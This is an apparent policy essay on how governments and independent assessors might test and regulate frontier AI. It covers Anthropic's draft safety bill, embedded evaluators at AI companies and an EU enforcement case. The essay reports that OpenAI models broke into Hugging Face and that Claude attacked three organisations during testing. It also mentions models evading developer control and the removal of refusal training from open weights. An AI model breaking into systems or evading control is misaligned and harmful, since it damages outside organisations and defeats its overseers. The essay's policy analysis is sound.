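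Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay, would report any such risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

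The word "imminent" could matter more than either number. A study of novices might show that a model greatly improves people's chances of growing a pathogen, without showing that anyone plans to try. The government would then have good evidence of a dangerous capability and perhaps no power to act on it. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. But a narrow trigger protects developers from officials who want to punish them for other reasons, which Anthropic has cause to fear after its dispute with the Pentagon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft.

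### Assessors whom the companies invited in

Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside assessors without waiting for a law. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that the company had given six staff members of the non-profit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within agreed scopes, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

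Unlike most institutes, these assessors can compare a company's conduct with its rules from the inside. In other respects they resemble an institute that only advises, since the developer decides what to do about their findings and publication is the only sanction. Anthropic likens its METR assessors to bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes, and the bank cannot end the arrangement.

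In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praises the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and calls for a law requiring them at every company. The White House's SI (super intelligence) Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The effect will depend on what the auditors may examine and whether developers face consequences for ignoring them.

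### Europe's first case

The European Commission may soon show how an authority with real powers uses them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, which Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

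The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisation. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission says it has only requested information so far and is still assessing the replies.

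The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The exemption lets researchers experiment without the paperwork that a finished product needs. The companies could also argue that a rule against mishaps in testing would discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

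But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The act gives this reading some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. The exemption also makes less sense once an experiment has harmed an outsider, just as a chemical laboratory's exemption from the rules for selling products would not allow it to let fumes drift into a neighbour's house.

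The act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. That may not help the Commission, because the act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well. The answer may therefore depend on whether each model was already on the European market. If it was, the developer already had duties for it, and the exemption for work before release is a weaker defence. OpenAI could also object that its breach happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine developers began.

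If the exemption does cover these incidents, it leaves a large gap. Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, and a limit on behaviour would not apply during that time. Criminal law may not help either, because computer crimes generally require intent and nobody at the companies meant to attack those organisations. European legislators could close the gap by applying incident reporting and a few basic duties, such as keeping test environments secure, to internal use as well.

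### Whether companies would stop cooperating

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins themselves, and heavy fines might discourage other companies from doing the same. Similarly, a company may stop sharing its models with an institute that can punish it. This risk is greatest for a country like Britain, which depends on foreign developers and has a smaller market than the United States or the EU.

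American aviation offers a partial solution. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator then usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. An institute could receive confidential reports of near misses, while a regulator punishes companies that conceal serious harm. Removing names would work less well in AI because so few companies build frontier models that a description of the incident might identify the company.

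A legal right to test would also make institutes less dependent on companies' goodwill, because a company that refused would be breaking the law. But it would do little to make employees candid. They can hand over the documents an institute demands without explaining which ones matter, so even a powerful institute would need protected whistleblowers and scientists whom developers respect.

### Who checks the testers

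Testers can become too close to the companies they test. They may hope for a job there, or soften a report to keep their access. A government can also misuse a testing body. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, argues that having no structured institution is worse, because companies' unvalidated claims then determine what happens to the public.

There is good reason to have an institute, but that does not make it trustworthy. Political misuse is a particular concern in the United States, where a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, block the same company's models. Congress could require the Secretary to publish the grounds for a block, let the block expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it, and have a second team repeat the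 decisive test. To limit developers' influence over the institute, Congress could also bar senior testers from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, though this would make recruitment harder because developers pay much better than governments.

### Governments' own uses

An institute inside a government is badly placed to restrict that government's armed forces. It usually has no right to access military programmes, and the minister who controls its budget sits in the same cabinet as the defence minister. An institute could still test whether a targeting system mistakes civilians for soldiers, but the defence ministry would have to invite it and could keep the results secret.

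Enforcement here has to come from outside the chain of command, mainly from legislators, courts and inspectors with security clearance, and they need a law to enforce. Senator Schiff's HALO Act, introduced in June, would write safety requirements for autonomous lethal strikes and AI-assisted domestic mass surveillance into American law, including a clear chain of command (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026). Under such a law, Congress could ask an institute's scientists to examine the Defense Department's test results. A treaty would be harder to enforce because a rival country's inspectors would have to look inside the same programmes.

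### Models that anyone can download

Since nobody can recall published weights, testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can fix weaknesses later. Testers of open-weight models should assume that someone will remove the refusal training.

In the United States, a rule that stops developers from publishing weights could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this right probably does not protect the weights themselves. But they regard restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, in which the government forbids expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of such restraints. They would probably be more likely to uphold a law that covered only specific, severe dangers and guaranteed a quick decision by a judge.

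An American law can't stop a developer in another country from publishing a model, but an institute can download the model and test it without permission. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can ask hosting websites to remove the model and can warn the hospitals or software makers most at risk. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more strictly, which would make it harder for someone to produce a pathogen, regardless of which model had helped them.
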